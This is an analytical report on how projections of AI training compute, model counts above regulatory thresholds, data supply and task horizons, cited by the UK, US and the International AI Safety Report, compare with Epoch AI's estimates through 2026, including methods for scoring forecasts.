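# How Well Did the AI Trend Projections Cited by Governments Hold Up?

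## Which projections did governments cite, and who made them?

Since 2023, governments have cited projections about artificial intelligence in official texts. These projections cover the computing power used to train the largest models, the number of models that will pass a size limit set in law, the date when developers will have used up the available text for training, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Governments took nearly all of these numbers from researchers, most of whom had measured a past trend and extended it.

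A regulator who attaches duties to large models has to know roughly how many there will be. The government texts that cite projections differ in standing. One is a statute that binds companies, and another is a discussion paper that the government behind it declines to treat as policy.

### The quantities

Training a model means having computers adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model with an estimated total above 10^26 FLOP in the database behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation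 that tracks AI development. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second or more, and assumes that developers achieve 20 to 60% of the peak. At 40%, one chip running for 100 days (Epoch AI's starting figure for the largest runs) performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations, so a developer needs some 29,000 such chips to reach 10^26 in that time.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in a rule, above which extra duties apply. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a developer above that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack. Compute suits a legal test because developers have to allocate it in advance,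 so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The US Commerce Department used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations, in a reporting rule that it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal also set a threshold for the speed of chip clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

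Developers measure training data in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Projections about data estimate when developers will want more tokens for one training run than there are in all the text people have written and made public.

A time horizon measures the ability of an AI agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal without human help, as a length of time. Testers measure how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then find the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Researchers usually report the growth of time horizons as a doubling time, the time it takes for the horizon to double.

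### Measurements, conditional projections and forecasts

Officials have mixed claims of very different strength in the same few paragraphs. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, is one example. Some of its claims are measurements of the past. It reports that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, that training data had grown by over 50% a year, and that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. These figures may be poor estimates, but they are not predictions.

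A conditional projection is a statement of what will happen if a named trend continues, without a claim that it will. The clearest one in the British paper is in a footnote. The officials started with a reported $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They assumed that spending was growing about threefold a year and calculated that a single training run would cost $150 billion after another seven years. (Tripling $50 million seven times gives about $109 billion. Reaching $150 billion requires growth of about 3.1 times a year, so the officials probably rounded the rate.) They used the result to argue that developers would need new approaches to keep up the pace beyond 2030.

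The same officials also forecast that rapid AI progress "is likely to continue for several years" and that investment in AI would keep growing rapidly over the next few years. In support of the first forecast, they reasoned that progress had come from algorithms, spending, hardware and improvements after training all at once, so a limit on any one of them was unlikely to stop progress overall. One could object that all four need money, but unlike the footnote on cost, this is an argument about what will happen.

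More than a year later, a much larger group of experts was more careful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) projected that, "if recent trends continue", some models would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026. It listed data, chips, capital and local energy supply as possible bottlenecks. It did not forecast what the models would be able to do, and described possible progress as "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The writing closed on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, before the report was published. Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the work, added a note saying that o3 had broken through on a test of abstract reasoning that he had until recently thought out of reach.

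If the trend breaks, a conditional projection is not logically false, because its condition was not met. That is a less convincing defence of the number itself, because somebody chose which trend to extend and for how long, and a reader who has to plan for 2026 will take the result as the experts' best guess. Bengio's group somewhat encouraged that reading when they wrote that, according to recent research, rapid scaling might remain physically feasible for at least several years.

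American officials, by contrast, forecast a direction but no figure, which leaves little else to test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, wrote in its proposed rule of September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that the number of people and companies under the rule "will also increase" as the technology advanced. BIS could be vague because it was certifying, as US law requires, that the rule would not burden many small businesses, and for that it only had to show that everyone affected was rich. It also expected the Secretary of Commerce to revise the thresholds over time, which might hold the number down.

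### Which texts carry a projection

Several documents that people often mention alongside these contain little besides thresholds. In its account of the EU AI Act, the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" then made models in the highest category, that this might change, and that it could adjust the threshold as the state of the art moved. It put the cost of training a model at the threshold, at the time, in the tens of millions of euros. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department, restating the order's terms, described a threshold of 10^26 for general models, a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and an instruction to keep both up to date. Both texts arguably rest on an expectation of growth, since they provide for revising their thresholds, but neither gives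 a quantity or a date for that growth, so the expectation cannot be checked.

The BIS *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is also an export control. It took effect in January 2025 and extended controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. BIS soon announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

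That leaves three documents with statements about the future that can be compared with events. The last column of the table gives the source of each number or, where there is no number, of the supporting evidence.

| Date | Issuing body and kind of text | Quantity | Kind of statement | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK government, discussion paper | Cost of compute for one training run, seven years on | Conditional projection | Officials' own sum, with a growth rate from Epoch AI's researchers |
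| October 2023 | UK government, discussion paper | Supply of training data after 2030 | Forecast | Epoch AI |
| October 2023 | UK government, discussion paper | Investment in AI over the next few years | Forecast | Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI |
| October 2023 | UK government, discussion paper | Chance of human-level AI by 2035 | Forecasts by others, which officials reported | Surveys of AI researchers, and a review by Holden Karnofsky |
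| September 2024 | BIS, proposed rule in the Federal Register | Number of companies above the reporting thresholds | Forecast without a figure | BIS, with Epoch AI's list of large models for the starting point |
| January 2025 | Independent experts under Bengio, commissioned by governments | Training compute of the largest models at the end of 2026 and in 2030 | Conditional projection | Recent growth estimates; the rate fits Epoch AI's |

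Time horizons are missing from the table because METR, the organisation that measures them, published its first series in March 2025, after the January edition of the expert report. Only later updates and editions could draw on it.

### The standing of the International AI Safety Report

Readers often mistake the International AI Safety Report, in the last row, for a joint statement by governments. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, where the countries present agreed to support it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments do help organize it. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the UN nominated its advisory panel, whose members in 2025 included officials of the US Commerce Department and the European AI Office. Britain's AI Safety Institute supplied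 part of the secretariat, and DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, promised to keep providing a secretariat until the report had a permanent home.

The experts who wrote the 2025 edition had full discretion over its content, and Bengio took ultimate responsibility for it. They recommended no policies and stated that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any single contributor, or any of the governments that supported it. The British minister who sent a copy to a parliamentary committee on the day of publication called it independent in his letter, UK government (2025). The 2026 edition kept the same form, with over 100 experts and a nominated panel, according to the press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The projected hundredfold increase in training compute should therefore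 be attributed to the experts, who reported what would follow from a trend, and not to the thirty governments that commissioned their synthesis.

### Epoch AI and METR

In the notes to the British paper, officials cited *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch AI's director, and colleagues, for the growth of compute. For training costs they cited Ben Cottier, and for algorithms Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, all Epoch AI researchers, along with a forthcoming Epoch AI analysis and an older study by two OpenAI researchers. Their only source on data was an Epoch AI paper, *Will we run out of data?*, which they credited to Sevilla in one note and to Pablo Villalobos in another.

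The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on Epoch AI's list of large models when it wrote that the threshold in the executive order exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The European Commission also took its training cost figure from Epoch AI.

Besiroglu and Anson Ho, both then at Epoch AI, were among the 28 members of the writing group for the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The experts' projections also suggest a link to Epoch AI. The experts described recent growth in training compute as about fourfold a year, which gives 64 times over three years, well short of the 100 times they projected. Epoch AI's own trend figure of 4.6 times a year gives 97 times over three years. Over the six years from the end of 2023 to the start of 2030 it gives about 9,500 times, close to the experts' figure of 10,000 for 2030. The match does not prove where the projection came from,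 since a group that rounds freely could have reached both numbers from other data, but that would be quite a coincidence.

Epoch AI has also worked with officials directly. Its 2025 study of model counts supplied the figure that BIS had left out, a median projection of over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Epoch thanked Mayank Adlakha, of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for "support and input throughout the project", but does not say that the department commissioned the study or chose its assumptions. The median scenario extends historical trends, and Epoch checked its scenarios against forecasts by 13 of its staff. It wrote the study with regulators in mind, and concluded that a fixed threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, so governments would have to expand their capacity to regulate or change the threshold.

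When London, Washington and the Bengio group give compatible figures, the agreement adds little confidence, because they all rely on Epoch AI's estimates and a mistake there would affect all of them. Epoch AI also keeps the database that most people would use to check whether its projections came true. It does publish its inclusion rules and acknowledge the gaps. The database omits unannounced models, for example, and is less complete well below the frontier, where at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP but only 84 were both notable and had a specific compute estimate. For the arrival of human-level AI, British officials relied on surveys of researchers instead of Epoch AI, and also reported that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years.

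METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, had a narrower role that began later. It was called ARC Evals until late 2023, and the British paper cites it under that name for a study in which agents built on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude attempted open-ended tasks. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent hires. Officials used the study to describe the limits of agents in 2023, and drew no trend from it. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that then housed ARC Evals, also sat on the eight-member panel that commented on the paper. With its series of March 2025, METR became the main source for the only quantity in this group that measures what AI systems can do rather than what goes into building them.

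## How can a projection be scored when the outcome is only an estimate?

The simplest score for a projection is the projected value divided by the observed value. A ratio above one means the projection was too high, and a ratio below one means it was too low. AI developers seldom publish the observed value, so it is usually an estimate with a wide margin of error, often one made by Epoch AI.

### The size of an error

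Suppose a government paper projects that the compute of the largest training run will grow fourfold a year for three years, but it grows only threefold a year. The projected growth is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64-fold, and the actual growth is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold. The projection is too high by a factor of 64/27, or about 2.4.

The error can also be measured in months, as the extra time the quantity needs to reach the projected level. This equals 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(growth), where ratio is the projected level divided by the observed one and growth is the observed yearly multiple. At threefold yearly growth, compute takes another 9.4 months to rise from 27 to 64 times its starting level, so the projection was about nine months early. Another measure is how long before the end of the period the projected curve passed 27, which is seven and a half months. The first measure is more useful to a regulator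 who prepared for a 64-fold increase and wants to know how much longer it will take.

Errors measured in months can be compared across quantities that grow at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a 2.4-fold error equals a little over six months of growth, and a tenfold error equals about 17 months.

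Errors in a growth rate compound. The invented paper's yearly growth factor was a third too high, which would have made its projection 5.6 times too high after six years. A long projection can therefore miss by more than a short one even if its growth rate was just as accurate.

Doubling times need converting into growth over a fixed period before comparison, since a shorter doubling time means faster growth. If a paper projects a doubling every eight months and the quantity doubles every six, it grows 16-fold in two years instead of the projected eightfold, so the projection for that date is too low by a factor of two.

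Ratios are erratic for small counts, so the difference should be reported beside the ratio. If a projection has three models above a threshold and only one appears, the projection is three times the actual count but wrong by only two models. Epoch AI reported the average miss as a number of models when it tested its method for projecting model counts on past data. It fitted the method to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would appear in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds. Starting from 2019, they were off by 8.5.

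### Intervals, conditions and deadlines

Some forecasters give a range instead of a single figure. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, ran their model of future releases 1,000 times and reported the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The outcome should fall inside a good 90% interval about nine times in ten, so one outcome can't show whether an interval was well drawn. Kumar and Manning also ran their model over the years 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every count in Epoch AI's database. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the test years, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy. Some intervals were also wide. The interval for models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

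The same weakness affects work on what AI systems can do. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which argues that progress may be levelling off, acknowledges that it judged its curves on the data used to fit them, as METR did with its own. It calls for more rigorous ways to assess such forecasts.

The ratio should use the middle value of an interval, with a separate note on whether the outcome fell inside. If a forecaster gives a range without a middle value, the error is measured from the end nearer the outcome. Epoch AI chose its "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios for model counts as plausible extremes and attached no probability to the span between them, so an outcome inside that span is little evidence of how good the median was.

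Evaluating a conditional projection means checking both the number and whether the condition held. Bengio's group projected a hundredfold increase in training compute, which could prove wrong because growth changed or because the group started from a poor estimate of the 2023 level. Both misses get the same score, and the condition is used only to explain the error.

Projections for 2030 cannot be scored yet. *Meta Models* (2026) offers a sensible precedent on a much smaller scale. It forecast the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of a language model that was still in training. The paper froze its first forecast in August 2026 and did not score later revisions. The training run crashed in September, about 15% of the way through. All 14 measurements made since the forecast fell inside the paper's 90% intervals, but it described its forecast for the finished model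 as untested. Similarly, a government projection for 2030 that looks on track in 2026 cannot be judged yet. But if an event projected for 2030 happens in 2026, we already know that the projection was too slow.

The test can also change between the projection and the outcome. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had tested on both versions. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390). Seven systems is a small sample, but the result suggests that a projection made on the old version could appear too slow only because METR had changed the test. A fair comparison uses the same version for the projection and the outcome, where METR has published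 estimates that allow it.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute that nobody disclosed

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it can estimate the figure in three ways, which it describes in *Estimation*, part of its database documentation.

The first method multiplies the number of chips by training time and achieved speed to get a total in FLOP, reversing the earlier calculation for 29,000 H100 chips. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed 30% of that speed and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

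The second method counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that passes once through 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Epoch AI prefers this method where it has the details, because it doesn't require guessing how fully the chips were used.

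The third method, for models whose developers disclose neither, estimates compute from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report results. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. To limit this, Epoch AI kept only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

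Epoch AI checked the third method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
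| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Qwen-2.5 72B, in the middle row, used less compute than the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate would have put it over. Five of the seven estimates in the full check were too high. The check may also be easier than the real task of estimating undisclosed models. The models left out for the check had known compute, while Epoch AI thought that the undisclosed ones, such as GPT-4o, were probably more efficient than the Llama 3 series. That would push the estimates for those models up further.

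The method has become less useful since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Epoch AI's analysis of why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main phase of training. A high benchmark score no longer implies a large training run, and Epoch AI did not use benchmarks to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 or similar models.

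Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each estimate. Nine times in ten, it expects the true value to be within a factor of three of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of ten of a "Likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, to about 3 × 10^27. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP. Using a slightly different scale, it marked nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It took only one figure, for Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement. It named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

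*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on openness, found that developers disclosed least about the models that probably used the most compute, where estimates matter most. Costa's audit, which runs to August 2026, shows the resulting gaps. Among 62 selected systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained parameters, had one. Costa chose the systems and does not claim a census, but the difference is too lopsided to be chance. If the biggest recent models are missing, the largest observed training run will be smaller than the true largest, and compute projections will look too high. Benchmark-based estimates that are too high have the opposite effect.

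### Which way a database errs

Counts of models have further biases, most of which make the count too low. One is reporting lag. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months, and some qualify only once enough researchers have cited them, which can take years. In Epoch AI's data, the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the fall in notable models began in an earlier year, as one would expect if the newest years were incomplete. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit for this reason. A count for the end of 2026 will probably keep rising well into 2027, and while it does, a projection of model counts will look higher relative to the outcome than it really was.

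The notability filter also lowers the count. Epoch AI put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025 but considered only 156 of them notable. The filter matters little near the frontier, because nearly every very large model qualifies on cost alone. It also does no harm when the projection and the outcome both refer to notable models under the same definition, but the definition has changed. Kumar and Manning worked with a list on which a model could qualify with over 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. Under the current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the citation threshold is 5,000, and a model that qualifies on cost must also have cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive model to date. A count under the new rules may therefore fall short of a projection based on the old ones even if developers released as many models as expected.

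Epoch AI also counts a base model once, however many versions its developer builds on it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model in its count, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. EU guidelines that Epoch AI cites treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, so regulators could find more models than Epoch AI does. They could also find fewer. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate models released only elsewhere, such as in China, and that the Act may not cover image and video generators, or models that were on the market before August 2025. The overall effect of these differences on the count is unclear, but any error they cause in a projection would concern the law's scope and would be little evidence about the pace of AI.

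### Verdicts

Each projection receives one of five verdicts. The factor of 1.5 in the table is a convention, equal to about three months of growth at a rate of five times a year.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ran fast | The projected value is more than 1.5 times the observed one, or the event comes more than three months after the projected date |
| Ran slow | The observed value is more than 1.5 times the projected one, or the event comes more than three months before the projected date |
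| Close | The values are within a factor of 1.5, or the dates within three months; for a range with no middle value, the outcome falls inside it |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead and no event has settled the matter |
| Cannot be observed | There is no published estimate of the outcome, or only speculative ones that fit more than one verdict |

If a projection names only a year, any date in that year counts as on time. A verdict is firm if every plausible value of the outcome supports it, and tentative if only the central estimate does. The invented projection of 64-fold growth was 2.4 times the observed 27-fold growth. If the 27 came from a "Confident" estimate, which is accurate to within a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 81. That range includes 64, so the verdict that the projection was too fast is tentative.

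## Did training compute grow as fast as projected?

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report contains the easiest projection to check in the official documents, since it gives a quantity, a multiple and a date. The report estimated that developers had been increasing the training compute of state-of-the-art models about fourfold a year. If recent trends continued, it projected, some models at the end of 2026 would take "roughly 100x more training compute than 2023's most compute-intensive models", rising to 10,000 times more by 2030. A later chapter used GPT-4 as the baseline instead, projecting "roughly 100x more compute than GPT-4 by the end of 2026" and around 10,000 times more by the end of the decade.

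The choice of baseline changes both the target for the end of 2026 and the growth needed to reach it. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A hundred times that is 2.1 × 10^27, and reaching it in 3.8 years requires growth of 3.4 times a year. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, is the largest model on Epoch's list from that year, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A hundred times that is 5 × 10^27, and reaching it in three years requires growth of 4.6 times a year. Fourfold annual growth from either model would have led to between 3 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so "roughly 100x" was a fair rounding of the trend.

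### Where the figures came from

The fourfold rate is a measurement of past growth. Bengio's group took it from Epoch AI's data, in which the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The group's interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had also used an Epoch AI chart, and attributed the growth mainly to companies' willingness to devote more data centre capacity to large training runs.

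The factor of 10,000 matches the result of Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Bengio's group credited for their chart of the limits to scaling. Epoch AI started from fourfold annual growth and examined whether physical limits would stop it before 2030. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, which is 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4. The hundredfold figure for 2026 looks like an earlier point on the same trend line.

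Epoch AI's conclusion was only about feasibility. It wrote that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a thorough analysis of such decisions was beyond its scope. Bengio's group kept that reservation, saying it was unclear whether the returns would justify the expense.

Fourfold annual growth was already much slower than an older and better-known estimate. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. By 2022 analysts were arguing that this could not last, mainly because of the cost. Bengio's group estimated that computing power per dollar improved 1.35-fold a year, so at the 2018 pace the cost of the largest run would have grown about 8.5-fold a year. Starting from the $50 million that British officials quoted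 for GPT-4, one run would have cost about $170 billion by the end of 2026.

The official projections did not rely on the 2018 rate. The British discussion paper projected a 55-million-fold increase over a decade, or about sixfold a year, and Bengio's group used fourfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites the 2018 study, but only as a precedent for forecasting by extending trends.

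### The largest known runs

Epoch AI's training compute estimates for the models most relevant to this check are below. There is no figure for GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

| Model and developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Low-precision |
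| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | Low-precision |
| Grok-3, xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 24 | None given |

In its public summary of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Training compute grew 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4 in two years and four months, or 3.9 times a year. Measured from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it grew about 4.3 times a year. So the trend that Bengio's group had described held almost exactly up to July 2025.

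However, the agreement depends on one company, xAI, which carried out both of the largest runs. Without them, the record would be Claude Opus 4's, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, and growth since GPT-4 would have been about 2.4 times a year. Growth was also uneven. The record grew fivefold a year until Grok-3 in February 2025 and then hardly moved, because Grok 4 used only slightly more compute.

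The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. Epoch AI seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that can be off by several times. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, put the model's main training phase at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, also described the project as an attempt at a tenfold jump, according to the web notes *GPT 4.5*. He said the company had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Even the higher figure is less than half of Grok-3's, so the record does not change.

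*AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives a different impression because it compares the median compute of notable models in each year, which rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. Those swings reflect which models entered the list each year more than growth in the largest runs, which Bengio's group projected. The median can fall even in a year when the largest run's compute triples, if enough small models make the list.

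### Estimates for 2026 models

No developer or research group has confirmed a training run larger than Grok 4's since July 2025, but two unofficial estimates put 2026 models well above it.

The newer one comes from the New York Times, which published figures for each generation of OpenAI's GPT models on 15 October 2026. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the newspaper put GPT-1, from 2018, at 18 quintillion calculations and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, at "nearly an octillion" (10^27). Astra would then have used about twice as much compute as Grok 4 and a little under 48 times as much as GPT-4, which would put average growth since GPT-4 at about three times a year. The newspaper's figure is reported second-hand here, so it should be given a wide margin of error.

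The other estimate comes from a commenter in the forum discussion under *My picture of the present in AI*, who considered Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. He assumed that a leading company could devote 300 megawatts of its late-2025 capacity to one run, enough to power about 200,000 H100 chips. Using low-precision 8-bit numbers, these chips perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second at peak. Three months at 40% of the peak gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The arithmetic is right, but it only describes what a company could have done with those chips. If the developer had trained in the older 16-bit format, the same chips would have delivered about half as much.

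The table divides the projected compute by each candidate for the largest run of 2026.

| Candidate for the largest run | Size (FLOP) | Ratio if the baseline is GPT-4 | Ratio if the baseline is Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, the largest known to Epoch AI in September 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, newspaper figure | 10^27 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Mythos or Spud, forum calculation | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

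Every ratio is above 1.5, so training compute grew more slowly than the hundredfold projection for each combination. At Epoch AI's trend rate of fivefold a year, the ratios correspond to delays of four to 17 months. If the newspaper is right about Astra, the delay is five or six months from the GPT-4 baseline and a year from the Gemini baseline.

The verdict is tentative, because a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP would make the GPT-4 version of the projection close to correct, and the forum calculation is only slightly below that. Developers of closed models have also disclosed so little about their 2026 releases that a larger run could have gone unnoticed. The verdict is firmer for the Gemini version, which is in the executive summary and is the one most officials would have read. That version would hold up only if there had been an undetected run of at least 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

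### Why the record stalled while spending grew

Until 2024, developers used nearly all of a model's training compute for pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training, which then shapes the model into something useful, took about a hundredth as much. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models let developers use far more compute in post-training, with gains large enough to justify it.

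Epoch AI illustrated the tenfold saving in pre-training with rough numbers for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had spent about $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, then with the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would have performed as well. These figures are illustrative, and elsewhere in the same analysis Epoch AI put the cost of GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. The ratio matters more here than the dollar amounts, though Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate too.

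This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself, or spent GPT-4.5's whole budget on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was short of time. Post-training at a larger scale needs more experiments, which run slowly on big models, and more specially prepared data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI released the smaller model as GPT-5 in August 2025.

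Other developers made similar choices. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs did not reliably produce the best models, either. In Transformer's late 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

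Developers were also short of chips. In the same article, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated how many chips a pre-training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would need. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about three months. An H100 is about three times as powerful as an A100, so the larger run would take some 800,000 H100s for months. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

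By the end of 2025 that was no longer true. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in December 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. That 17-fold increase is about fourfold a year, the rate Bengio's group had projected for training compute. The run in You's example would have used a little under half of the company's chips. So OpenAI could arguably have trained a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute in 2026, but the evidence suggests it had better uses for the chips.

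Much of the new capacity went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). Final training runs used less than half of the research compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, press reports indicated that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Anthropic's spending also rose. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

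A projection of the largest final run therefore measures a shrinking share of developers' computing. Training compute is also getting harder to define. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute used for a larger model that generated its training text. If it should, some recent models used far more compute than their estimates suggest.

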